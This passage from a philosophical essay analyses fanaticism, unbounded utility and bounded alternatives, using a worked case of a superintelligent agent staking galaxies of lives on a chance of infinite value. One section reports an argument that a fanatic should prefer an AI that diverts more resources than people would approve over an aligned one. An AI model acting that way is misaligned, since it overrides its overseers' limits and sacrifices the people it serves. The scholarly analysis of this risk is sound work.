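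Bostrom doubts this because the probabilities would have to cancel perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond." They depend on how simple each hypothesis seems, loose analogies, what authorities have said and hunches, so it would be close to a miracle if they always balanced exactly. If they don't, the argument backfires and the agent sacrifices finite goods because of a hunch.

In the worked case, suppose that diverting galaxies also raises the chance of infinite harm, by 99.9% as much as it raises the chance of endless good lives. The net difference is then 10^-15·√x, which still rises all the way to x = 1, so the agent diverts everything. If the figure were 100.1%, the agent would drop the scheme. But the people wouldn't get the galaxies back, because the rule would require using them for anything else that raised the net difference, such as making an infinite catastrophe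 less likely.

Chen and Rubio's treatment of rival gods also counts against cancellation. In their example, one god rewards only its own followers, another rewards everyone, and a third rewards only atheists. With credences of 50%, 30% and 10%, respectively, the best choice is to follow the first god. With credences of 10%, 20% and 20%, the best choice is atheism. There is still a best choice despite the infinite rewards and punishments, and small differences in credence would be enough to decide it.

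Cancellation seems right for effects nobody can predict. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss minds that random fluctuations might assemble long after the last stars burn out. Our choices may affect which ones appear, but we have no idea how, so every option gives the same probability of any particular mind, and we can ignore these minds. But an agent that plans to keep minds running forever has a theory of how its spending would affect the result. The more it has learned, the less plausible it is that its options balance exactly.

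### Would the best plan look like ordinary morality?

Bostrom's other argument assumes that the most likely infinite possibility favors the same acts as ordinary morality, so the infinite possibilities don't have to cancel out. He calls a premise of this kind an empirical stabilizing assumption.

He gives a theological example and a naturalistic one. In the first, a god will give everyone eternal life if humanity as a whole is good enough, and will otherwise end the world. Someone who thinks this is by far the most likely route to infinite value should be good and encourage others to be good. In the second, our descendants may discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. The best we can do toward this now is to help a decent civilization survive, which means ending hunger and not committing genocide. The discovery can be arbitrarily unlikely, as long as decent behavior makes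 it more likely than the alternatives do.

Such an assumption works only if one infinite scenario is much more likely than its rivals, which could otherwise favor different acts, and if the best acts in that scenario are ones ordinary morality would accept. Bostrom thinks the naturalistic example is plausible for us, and concludes that accepting the rule might not change our behavior much. He still finds it odd that, under the rule, genocide would be wrong ultimately because it lowers the chance of infinite good.

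The agent in the worked case is the descendant in Bostrom's story, and it already has the physics. Humans who want their successors to succeed have to look after the society that will produce them, but a superintelligence probably doesn't need 10^40 flourishing people to help with its research. It might keep a few as a source of ideas. Any energy used to support more people would be unavailable for the attempt at infinite value, so the assumption no longer protects them.

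The agent might still support the 10^40 lives if infinite value depended on how it treated people. Perhaps simulators would reward an agent that looked after its creators and shut down one that didn't. But the agent would have to consider this guess about simulators a likelier route to infinite value than any scheme that needs the galaxies.

An acausal link between infinitely many similar agents could have the same effect, because looking after people would already bring infinite good. Bostrom points out that these ordinary infinite stakes would outweigh the far-fetched ones. But the benefit disappears if the agent also ranks larger infinities above smaller ones, because even a remote chance of a larger infinity would outrank all the lives these agents could save together.

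## Arguments that the agent is right

Most of the rules in the last section lead the agent to divert everything to long shots because they let even a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweigh any sure good. An agent that maximizes expected value assumes this. Wilkinson and others have tried to derive it from weaker principles that people who distrust expected value might also accept. If one of these arguments works, an agent that refuses every long shot is making a mistake.

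The main obstacle to accepting that the agent is right is that the conclusion seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions about a one in a trillion chance are probably unreliable too.

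Wilkinson's reply to another common objection doesn't help the agent. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy only over many repetitions, and each of us lives only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so if everyone takes long shots, some will succeed. But the agent in the worked case controls every galaxy it could ever reach and stakes them all at once. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many other decision-makers, but their long shots will all succeed or all fail if success depends on laws of physics that they share.

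### The continuum argument

Wilkinson's first argument, which originates with Nicholas Beckstead, begins with the claim that a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the chance by another 0.0001% also seems worth it if the number of lives saved again becomes vastly larger, and the same seems true of each further cut.

1. There is some small proportion, such as 1%, by which it is always worth cutting the chance of a prize if the prize grows enough.
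2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Therefore, any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a given sure good if the prize is large enough.

Suppose the agent in the worked case starts with 10^40 good lives for certain, and each trade cuts its chance of success by 1% and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After 2,750 trades, it has a chance of just under one in a trillion of producing 10^2,790 lives. If each trade was an improvement, this gamble is better than the certain 10^40 lives.

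The continuum argument leaves open how large the prize has to be. Sandberg and Manheim put the limit on information in the reachable universe at about 10^122 bits, so no scheme in this universe could support 10^2,790 lives. Even if a life took only one bit, the agent could stay within the limit only by accepting each 1% cut in probability for a gain of about 7% in the prize. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still turn down every finite long shot that known physics allows. They would have more trouble turning down a chance of endless lives, because endless lives are better than 10^2,790.

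Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory is roughly a fanatical one. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory denies premise 2.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a dangerous loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

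A timid agent might have a bounded utility function on which 10^40 lives already achieve 99.9999% of the maximum. It would then refuse to add a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything, even for a million times as many lives or endless lives. A non-transitive agent likes every trade but does not prefer the final gamble to the original sure thing. Unless it looks ahead, it still stakes the galaxies on that gamble by accepting the trades one at a time.

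The best reply is to deny premise 1. The premise is most convincing when the chance of success is high, but the argument needs it to hold at every probability. Wilkinson concedes that denying it has no obvious drawback except that it clashes with intuition, and that this may seem worth accepting to avoid fanaticism. The continuum argument alone leaves the intuition behind premise 1 in conflict with the intuition against fanaticism, and the other arguments try to show that refusing long shots has further drawbacks.

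### Scale dependence or extreme sensitivity

Wilkinson's next argument asks what an agent that refuses long shots would do if the sure good were much smaller.

1. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number. Wilkinson calls this Scale Independence.
2. A minuscule difference in probability should not matter more than an astronomical difference in the prize.
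3. An agent that refuses every long shot must violate one of these principles.
4. Therefore, it should not refuse every long shot.

Suppose the agent will not give up 10^40 guaranteed lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, however large. If it would give up one guaranteed life for the same chance of some prize V, its ranking of options depends on scale, because it refuses the same deal when the lives and the prize are both multiplied by 10^40.

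If the agent would not give up even one second of one life for a one in a trillion chance of a prize, however large, there must be a cutoff between one in a trillion and certainty. No prize with a probability just below the cutoff is better than any prize with a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. If the cutoff were one in a million, the agent would prefer a 1 in 999,999 chance of one good second to a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of 10^60 good lives. It would also need to know its probabilities more precisely than is possible.

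Wilkinson defends Scale Independence by distinguishing moral value from money. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but an extra good life is worth the same however many there already are. Moral value also has no natural unit, so two outcomes with values of 1 and 2 on one scale can have values of 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 on another.

The strongest reply separates the value of lives from the right attitude to risk. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a view on which the agent should maximize the expected value of a bounded utility function that is distinct from the amount of good. The last of the 10^40 lives is then as good as the first, but an agent may still reasonably want to secure a good future before gambling on a better one. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much good counts as a lot, and the value of lives doesn't determine whether the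 utility function should start to level off at 10^10 lives or at 10^40.

A fanatic can also be accused of extreme sensitivity, because the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability matters enormously to it. Wilkinson replies that zero differs in kind from any positive probability, and that a fanatic can still ignore a finite prize if its probability is low enough. The second point doesn't hold for infinite prizes. How the agent uses 4 billion galaxies could depend on whether it puts the chance of endless lives at zero or at 1 in 10^(43 trillion), and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely.

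### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas also support the trades in the continuum argument with a principle called Separability, which says that if something will be the same whichever option you choose, it should not affect which option is better. For example, if a galaxy the agent can't affect will contain 1,000 people only if a certain event occurs, those people should not affect which of the agent's two options is better.

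| | 50% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives from option A | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives from option B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with A | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

1. A 50% chance of a million lives is better than a 1% chance of a thousand, so A is better than B.
2. By Separability, A is still better when the total includes the distant galaxy.
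3. Therefore, a 50% chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 51% chance of 1,000.

A timid agent refuses this kind of trade at some point, so its choice must depend on lives in a galaxy it can't affect.

Wilkinson's version adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximize average happiness. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has a similar problem.

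One way to refuse long shots is to violate Background Independence, the principle that adding a fixed amount of good to every outcome should not change the ranking. Many bounded utility functions violate it. Suppose the agent's utility is n/(n + 10^40), where n is the number of good lives that ever exist. If there are no other lives, 10^40 lives have a utility of 0.5, and the agent would not trade them for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize. But if more than about 10^52 good lives exist beyond its reach, its utility is already so close to the maximum that another 10^40 lives hardly matter. It would then give up those lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize. The agent's treatment of people in its own galaxy would therefore depend on its estimate of how many people live in galaxies it can never visit.

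An agent that respects Background Independence still faces a version of the objection, which concerns uncertainty about remote events.

1. One gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some of them. This is called Stochastic Dominance.
2. If the agent is uncertain enough about the value of remote events, a long shot can be better than a sure good in this way once those events are included.
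3. Therefore, an agent that refuses the long shot when it knows what happened in ancient Egypt may have to accept it when it doesn't know.

The sure good raises the total by a fixed amount, so it helps reach a given level only if the remote events fall just short of it. The long shot can reach that level however badly the remote events turned out, if its prize is large enough. When uncertainty about the remote events is spread widely enough, falling just short is so unlikely that the long shot's tiny chance of success adds more to the probability of reaching the level. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much thicker tails than the usual one. In the worked case, its width parameter would need to be at least 10^52 lives, and the prize would need to be finite but large enough.

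Russell replies that if the number of happy lives is all that matters, Separability can't be true in general, because it conflicts with Stochastic Dominance in gambles with infinitely many possible payouts, such as the St Petersburg game. Fanatics therefore also have to let distant events matter in some cases. They could restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and this version still supports fanaticism. But Russell points out that the natural reason for believing the restricted version, that unaffected events are irrelevant, supports the full version too.

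This reply works better against Beckstead and Thomas's argument than against Wilkinson's, because Background Independence is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. So the bounded agent above still has something to explain. But the reply does show that some dependence on uncertainty about remote events is unavoidable, which makes Wilkinson's version for uncertain agents much less damaging.

### The Indology objection

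Wilkinson thinks that uncertainty about remote events creates a worse problem for people who reject fanaticism. His example is the Indus Valley civilization (about 3300 to 1300 BCE), which archaeologists know less about than they do about ancient Egypt.

1. If you know that a long shot would seem no better than a sure good whatever you learned about the Indus Valley, you should already judge it no better. Russell calls this principle Negative Reflection.
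2. An agent that rejects fanaticism must sometimes judge the long shot better while it is uncertain about the Indus Valley.
3. If it accepts Background Independence, it will judge the long shot no better once it knows the facts, whatever they are.
4. Therefore, it violates Negative Reflection.

An agent in this position does seem to act irrationally. It could spend a billion years surveying remote galaxies, knowing in advance that every possible result would lead it to keep its people alive, but if it skipped the survey, it would have to stake their future on the long shot.

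But Russell shows that Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic must value some gambles more than any payout they could yield, so learning the result of such a gamble is always a disappointment. Wilkinson's premises therefore can't all be true, so his argument can't establish fanaticism. Negative Reflection also has trouble with ordinary choices. Many people think a three-day hike can be neither better nor worse than a moving one-person show without the two being equally good, but Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together rule this out.

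Russell then tries a weaker principle, the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, then whichever is better when it does happen is better overall. Together with Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence and some technical assumptions, this implies fanaticism about gains, fanaticism about losses, or both. Fanaticism about losses means accepting any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one.

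A utility function that prevents fanaticism about gains can still produce fanaticism about losses. In one of Russell's examples, n happy lives have a utility of −2^−n. This function respects Background Independence, and because it never rises above zero, the agent refuses extreme long shots at gains. But if negative values of n represent miserable lives, disutility doubles with each life, and the agent would choose one miserable life for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of 40. A designer who used this function to stop the agent from gambling on endless happy lives might find it spending the same galaxies on preventing remote chances of suffering.

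Russell compares the main consistent positions and finds all of them strange.

| Position | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a separate bounded utility for each region | Separability and Negative Reflection | The idea that enough good in one region can always make up for a loss in another |
| Apply one bounded utility function to the total | Negative Reflection and trade-offs between regions | Background Independence, in general |
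| Use only Stochastic Dominance, as Tarsney has proposed | Background Independence | Many comparisons, including whether extreme long shots are better or worse than sure goods |
| Accept fanaticism | Background Independence and the Sure Thing Principle | Separability and Negative Reflection in some infinite cases |

### The rescue argument

Kowalczyk argues from what is good for each person. In the example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a single rescue boat can go to just one of them. One person lives on the small island, which the boat would certainly reach. Four people live on the large island, but the boat would have only a one-in-three chance of reaching it because the sea may be too rough.

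1. In a rescue, an option is better if it gives every affected person a greater chance of survival.
2. Saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of other people.
3. Two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.
4. If one option is at least as good as another, and that is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

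Suppose nobody knows who lives on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. If the boat heads for the small island, each of the five people has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If it heads for the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. Heading for the large island is better for everyone, so it is better overall. Since it doesn't matter who is saved, it is still better when the captain knows who lives where.

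The argument works for any numbers, as long as heading for the large island saves more people on average. With 10^40 people on the small island and a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the large one, the large island must have more than 10^52 people. Expected value gives the same break-even point in the worked case, so this argument, unlike the continuum argument, establishes how large the prize must be.

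The argument is also harder to reject for people who ignore tiny probabilities. With 2 × 10^52 people on the large island, heading there doubles each person's chance of survival, from about 5 × 10^-13 to 10^-12. Even someone who normally ignores such small chances would presumably prefer the larger one. Kowalczyk shows that the argument is compatible even with a strongly risk-averse view that always gives priority to the worst-off.

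However, the agent in the worked case isn't rescuing anyone. If it doesn't attempt the scheme, the people it might have created will never exist, and many philosophers deny that this is bad for them. The argument would apply more directly if the agent had 2 × 10^52 minds in storage and could save only some of them from deletion. Kowalczyk also notes that the conclusion is about which option is better, and a conclusion about what the agent ought to do requires a more controversial assumption.

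The argument also fails if the evidence allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, because the long shot may then be at best no worse than the sure good. The evidence could easily allow such probabilities for an infinite-value hypothesis, since nobody knows how to put a lower limit on the chance that, say, a simulation has an exit.

The most serious problem arises when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk imagines an endless row of people in danger and two ways to help. One saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other saves the second person with probability 1/3, the next two with probability 2/9, the next four with probability 4/27, and so on. Every person is more likely to survive with the first method, so it should be better. But both methods have the same probability of saving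 any given number of people, so they should be equally good.

Kowalczyk answers that "better" has no single correct meaning in such cases. Galileo found a similar puzzle about the whole numbers and their squares. Only some whole numbers are squares, but each whole number can be paired with its own square, so there seem to be fewer squares than whole numbers and also just as many. Mathematicians can extend "fewer" to infinite collections in more than one way without changing its meaning for finite ones. Kowalczyk suggests that the same is true of "better", and that fanaticism about finite rescues is correct on every reasonable way of extending the word.

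This is a good defense of finite fanaticism, but it creates a problem for the agent. If "better" has several equally good meanings in cases where infinitely many people might exist, there may be no fact about which of the agent's plans for endless lives is best.

### What the finite arguments leave open

Anyone who accepts finite fanaticism must also prefer a long shot at endless good lives to any sure good, for the reasons given in the first section. So if one of the arguments above succeeds, diverting everything in the worked case is better than diverting nothing.

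It doesn't follow that diverting everything is better than diverting 25%. Both plans have some chance of endless lives, and the 25% plan also supports 7.5 × 10^39 lives for certain. The agent could still reach that conclusion with the Sure Thing Principle if it treats all endless futures as equally good and assumes that the larger attempt succeeds whenever the smaller one would. If both attempts would succeed, the plans are equally good. If the smaller attempt would fail, full diversion still has a chance of about 1 in 2 trillion of producing endless lives, which is better than the sure lives according to finite fanaticism. But the Sure Thing Principle is more controversial than Stochastic Dominance, and it is incompatible with theories that allow risk aversion.

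The finite arguments also don't show how to rank worlds that are already infinite, or new universes that contain both infinite happiness and infinite suffering. The methods in the last section rank these cases differently, and accepting finite fanaticism doesn't settle which method is right.

### Should a fanatic want a fanatical AI?

Defenders of fanaticism often draw fairly conventional practical conclusions from it. One defender argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that it favors reducing existential risks, including those from AI, because even a small improvement in humanity's prospects could affect an enormous future. The same writer finds it relatively plausible that infinite value would come from God and an eternal relationship with the people we help, which would mostly favor ordinary good deeds.

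A commenter replied that a fanatic should care little about whether future people live well, and should support a stable totalitarian state if it offered a slightly better chance of infinite value. The commenter suggested that the best plan might be to fill the universe with computers that search for ways to produce infinite value until the universe runs down, and only then to act. On this view, people should want a fanatical AI rather than an aligned one.

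Shiller (2022), in *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, similarly argues that effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, should support projects such as creating extra quantum branches if they accept fanaticism. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, these branches are copies of the world. Shiller considers fanaticism rational in theory but unreasonable in practice.

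The commenter is right about the AI if infinite value has lexical priority over finite value. Suppose an aligned AI would divert 1% of the galaxies because that is all people would approve, giving it a 1 in 10^13 chance of producing endless lives, compared with 1 in 10^12 for a fanatical AI. Raising humanity's chance of surviving long enough to build either from 80% to 90% would increase the chance of endless lives by an eighth, while choosing the fanatical AI would increase it tenfold. Someone who gives infinite value this priority should therefore prefer the fanatical AI unless trying to build it would make humanity less than a tenth as likely to end up with a working superintelligence. Reducing existential risk is still good on this view, but mainly because humanity has to survive long enough to build the AI.

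The agent would have to stop searching while it still had enough energy to make an attempt, because if it searched until the universe ran down, it would have no energy left to act on the results.

The defender replied that people should be uncertain about ethics and want AI to reflect on it. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a fanatic who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value. Even for someone who is 90% sure that fanaticism is false, the infinite stakes in the other 10% would dominate the calculation. To prefer a reflective AI, they need a non-fanatical way of handling uncertainty about ethics.

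A person who accepts only finite fanaticism may think, as in the continuum example, that a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify giving up 10^40 lives only if the prize were about 10^2,790. If they also gave no credence to endless lives, no prize within reach would be large enough, and they could consistently want an AI that kept the 10^40 people alive.

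## Arguments that the decision rule is wrong

The arguments for fanaticism in the last section mostly concern gambles with a few finite outcomes. When a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent that maximizes an unbounded total runs into contradictions and sums that have no answer. These failures don't depend on intuitions about long shots, so a fanatic can't dismiss them by saying that people have poor intuitions about tiny probabilities.

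### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first version of the St Petersburg game in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n units of some prize, where n is the number of flips. If the units are good lives, the player has a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight and so on. Each outcome adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every prize is finite.

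The agent in the worked case would therefore swap its certain 10^40 lives for one play of the game. Half the time it would end up with two lives. To win at least 10^40, it would need 132 tails in a row, which has a chance of about 2 in 10^40.

Daniel Bernoulli tried to resolve the St. Petersburg paradox by arguing that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the paradox returns if each extra unit of the prize keeps its value, as good lives do for an agent that adds up the value of every life.

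The game also leads the agent to give up value to avoid an offer it could simply decline. Kosonen gives an example that originates with Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. With lives as the currency, the agent holds a ticket that yields one life more than the standard game. Once it learns its prize, it will give up 100 lives to swap that prize for a standard ticket, because the prize is finite and the ticket's expected value is infinite. It can foresee this, and it would rather keep the better ticket. So it gives up 50 lives now for a guarantee that nobody will offer the swap.

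The best-known argument for maximizing expected utility doesn't support this agent's decision rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom, Continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then B is better than some gamble that yields either A or C. If A is a St Petersburg ticket, every such gamble has infinite expected value, however small the chance of A, so B is never better. Endless lives break the axiom in the same way. The theorem therefore supports only bounded utility functions. The agent could drop Continuity, but it would then need another reason to maximize expected utility.

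One argument for maximizing expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Kosonen responds with a case in which Satan offers Pascal a coin flip every fifty years. If the coin ever lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for the next fifty years. Pascal and his descendants could accept 20 million times before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and their chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting every time maximizes expected value but almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture, so refusing is the policy most likely to work out best in the long run.

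### Doubling the stakes at 51%

The same problem arises with ordinary odds. Suppose the agent can stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling its lives and a 49% chance of destroying them all. One round has an expected value of 1.02 times the stake, so the agent plays. If it wins, it plays again for the same reason. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times the original stake, but the agent has only a 0.12% chance of having anything left.

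After 41 rounds, the agent has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of 2.2 × 10^52 lives and otherwise has nothing. In the worked case, it takes almost exactly this gamble if it diverts everything for a finite prize of that size. Anyone who approves that diversion should also approve 41 rounds of the bet.

Stopping is never the best choice, because another round always raises the expected value, but an agent that never stops will lose everything with probability 1. A defender of the rule can reply that physical limits would end the game. Even if a life took up only one bit, Sandberg and Manheim's storage limit for the reachable universe would allow only 272 doublings. But after 272 doublings, the agent's chance of having anything left would be about 3 in 10^80.

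### Lotteries that are better than themselves

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that no consistent ranking of gambles can include an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, and also satisfy Dominance. Dominance is the condition that replacing every prize in a gamble with something better makes the gamble better.

For example, suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of one good life, a 1/8 chance of three, a 1/16 chance of nine, and so on. Now suppose each outcome, including nothing, is replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, since a half chance of one life is better than nothing, a half chance of three lives is better than one life, and so on. But the chance of one life is now half of 1/2, which is 1/4, the chance of three lives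 is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on, so the result is the original lottery. Dominance therefore implies that the lottery is better than itself.

The problem gets worse if harms are also unlimited. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of one good life, a 1/4 chance of three lives as bad as the first is good, a 1/8 chance of nine good ones, a 1/16 chance of 27 bad ones, and so on. If the agent pairs the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is bad on balance. If it sets the first outcome aside and pairs the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first outcome is good and every pair is good on balance. By this reasoning, the lottery is both worse and better than nothing. An agent that plans to make universes containing both happiness and suffering could face gambles like this.

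Richer number systems such as the surreals don't remove the contradictions, because the proofs use only comparisons between gambles and never assign them numbers.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, but concedes that someone may have unbounded preferences. Yudkowsky had earlier written that "the utility function is not up for grabs." Christiano suggests that anyone committed to unbounded utility should take the drastic step of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty when making decisions.

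Readers of the post proposed milder alternatives. The agent could consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes, or it could hold that extreme outcomes are so improbable that the sums always converge. Christiano doubts that the first keeps the spirit of unbounded utility. Parents deciding how to raise a child affect how the child will act in every situation it might face, so if there are infinitely many such situations, their decision has infinitely many possible outcomes. Against the second, Christiano's own beliefs about how many happy people exist already seem to resemble a St Petersburg gamble, in which the sum diverges.

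### When every policy has the same expected utility

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) shows that a standard theoretical model of a superintelligent agent has a related problem. The agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation, and it gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal AI, is one such agent. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility has no upper limit, and a program can find outcomes of ever higher utility, then every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

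The proof compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast utilities grow. The agent's probabilities for different programs fall no faster than some computable formula. But short programs can generate numbers that outgrow any computable formula, and an environment can offer that much utility. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least one unit to the expected utility, so the sum never converges.

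The theorem assumes that utility depends on the agent's own observations. De Blanc admits that this is questionable, since people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. The assumption also doesn't fit an aggregative agent, which counts lives whether or not it observes them. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches an argument that applies to such agents. A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then build a universe whose size depends on a number m. Specifying m takes about log m bits, so the program's probability falls only in proportion to 1/m. If the universe's value grows at least in proportion to m, the expected value is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

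De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, have a utility function that no program can compute, consider fewer environments, or have a bounded utility function, which de Blanc calls the simplest option. Considering fewer environments means assigning zero probability to the rest. Kosonen objects to assigning a hypothesis zero probability just because it causes trouble for a decision rule, arguing that only evidence should determine probabilities.

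If the agent reports that full diversion has the highest expected value, it must have restricted its hypotheses, its utility or its arithmetic. The people judging its plan should ask what it restricted, since that choice could be the reason this plan ranks above the others.

### Bounded utility in the worked case

Suppose the agent's utility is n/(n + 10^39), where n is the number of good lives, and endless lives are worth 1. The best diversion can be worked out in four steps.

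1. Diverting nothing gives 10^40 lives, which have a utility of 10/11, or about 0.91. Success would add at most the remaining 1/11.
2. If the agent diverts a share x and fails, its utility is (10 − 10x)/(11 − 10x). For small x, this is about 10/11 − (10/121)x, so diversion costs 10/121 per unit of x.
3. The chance of success is 10^-12·√x, so the expected gain is about 10^-12·√x/11. It grows at a rate of 10^-12/(22√x).
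4. The two rates are equal when √x = 5.5 × 10^-13, so x is about 3 × 10^-25.

The agent diverts somewhat more than the mass of Jupiter, which is far less than one galaxy. That matter could still support about 3 × 10^15 lives, nearly 400,000 times the present human population, and the agent gives it up for a chance of success of about 1 in 2 × 10^24. A bounded agent therefore still pursues the long shot, but with only a tiny share of its resources.

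The result depends on how many lives it takes to reach half the maximum utility, here 10^39. If it takes K lives instead, the best diversion x satisfies √x = 10^-12·(10^40 + K)/(2 × 10^40), up to a maximum of 1.

| Lives at half the maximum utility (K) | Best diversion | Certain lives given up |
|---|---|---|
| 10^39 | 3 × 10^-25 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 10^46 | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^35 |
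| 10^52 | 25% | 2.5 × 10^39 |
| 2 × 10^52 or more | 100% | 10^40 |

A ceiling on value protects people only if it is low enough, because under a high ceiling the agent acts as if endless lives were worth some large but finite number of lives.

### What a ceiling costs

A low ceiling also has odd effects. Kosonen compares two options that depend on a coin toss. The first gives a very large number of happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. The second gives far more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. If the first number of lives is near the ceiling, the agent should choose the first option to avoid the extra headache. With K at 10^39, this happens at about 10^84 lives if a headache is as bad as a millionth of a life is good. Similarly, with a floor under bad outcomes, a chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of vastly more miserable lives.

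Kosonen also shows that a bounded agent that ranks outcomes by total well-being sometimes chooses options that are worse for some people and better for no one. In Kowalczyk's rescue, for example, with 10^40 people on the small island and 2 × 10^52 on the large one, the agent sends the boat to the small island. If nobody knows who lives where, this halves everyone's chance of survival. Because the agent's utility depends on the total number of lives, its choices can also depend on people it can't affect, as in the Egyptology objection.

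A ceiling on utility also doesn't stop the agent from making large sacrifices for tiny changes in probability. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that most real decisions involve a small shift in a moderate probability, such as a slightly lower risk of extinction. When a very good future is already likely, extra lives in it add almost nothing to a bounded utility function, so the agent gives up a great many of them to make that future slightly more likely.

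Suppose there is a small chance that a catastrophe will destroy all 10^40 lives. An agent that maximizes the expected number of lives would give up 10^28 of them to cut that risk by one in a trillion. The bounded agent with K at 10^39 would give up 11 times as many. With K at 10^30, it would give up 10^38, or 1% of all the lives it could support. So a designer who lowers K to stop the agent from gambling could end up with one that spends whole galaxies guarding against remote threats.

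### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution to the St Petersburg game was to ignore outcomes with a very small probability. In the worked case, an agent that ignores probabilities below 10^-10 diverts no resources to the long shot, because even using all 4 billion galaxies would give only a 10^-12 chance of infinite value.

Kosonen reports several proposals for the threshold below which probabilities should be ignored. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, based on the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 37 and 47. Monton's more recent suggestion is 1 in 2 quadrillion. The agent diverts nothing under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. Under Monton's, any attempt that uses more than 1,000 galaxies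 is likely enough to pass the threshold, and since the prize is infinite, the agent diverts everything.

What the agent does also depends on how it groups its schemes. Suppose it finds a thousand separate routes to endless lives, each with a 10^-12 chance of success if it gets 4 million galaxies. If the agent judges the routes one at a time, each falls below the 10^-10 threshold, so it diverts nothing. If it judges them together, the chance that at least one works is about 10^-9, so it diverts all 4 billion galaxies. The agent can also split outcomes so finely that every detailed version of the safe future falls below the threshold too.

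Kosonen discusses treating outcomes of equal utility as a single outcome. The thousand routes to endless lives would then count as one. But if each route led to a slightly different finite number of lives, such as 10^60 and 10^60 + 1, they would count separately, so the fate of 4 billion galaxies would depend on a difference of one life.

A version called tail discounting avoids the grouping problem. The agent lists a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed slice of probability at each end. If each slice is 10^-10, the agent diverts no resources for one route but all of them for a thousand, because most of the thousand routes' combined 10^-9 chance lies outside the slice.

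Tarsney notes that tail discounting doesn't restrain the agent when the probabilities are moderate. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 10^60 lives whatever the agent does, and diverting everything raises that chance by one in a trillion. The change falls in the middle of the ranked outcomes, not in the tails that the rule discounts, so the agent counts it in full and gives up 10^40 lives for it.

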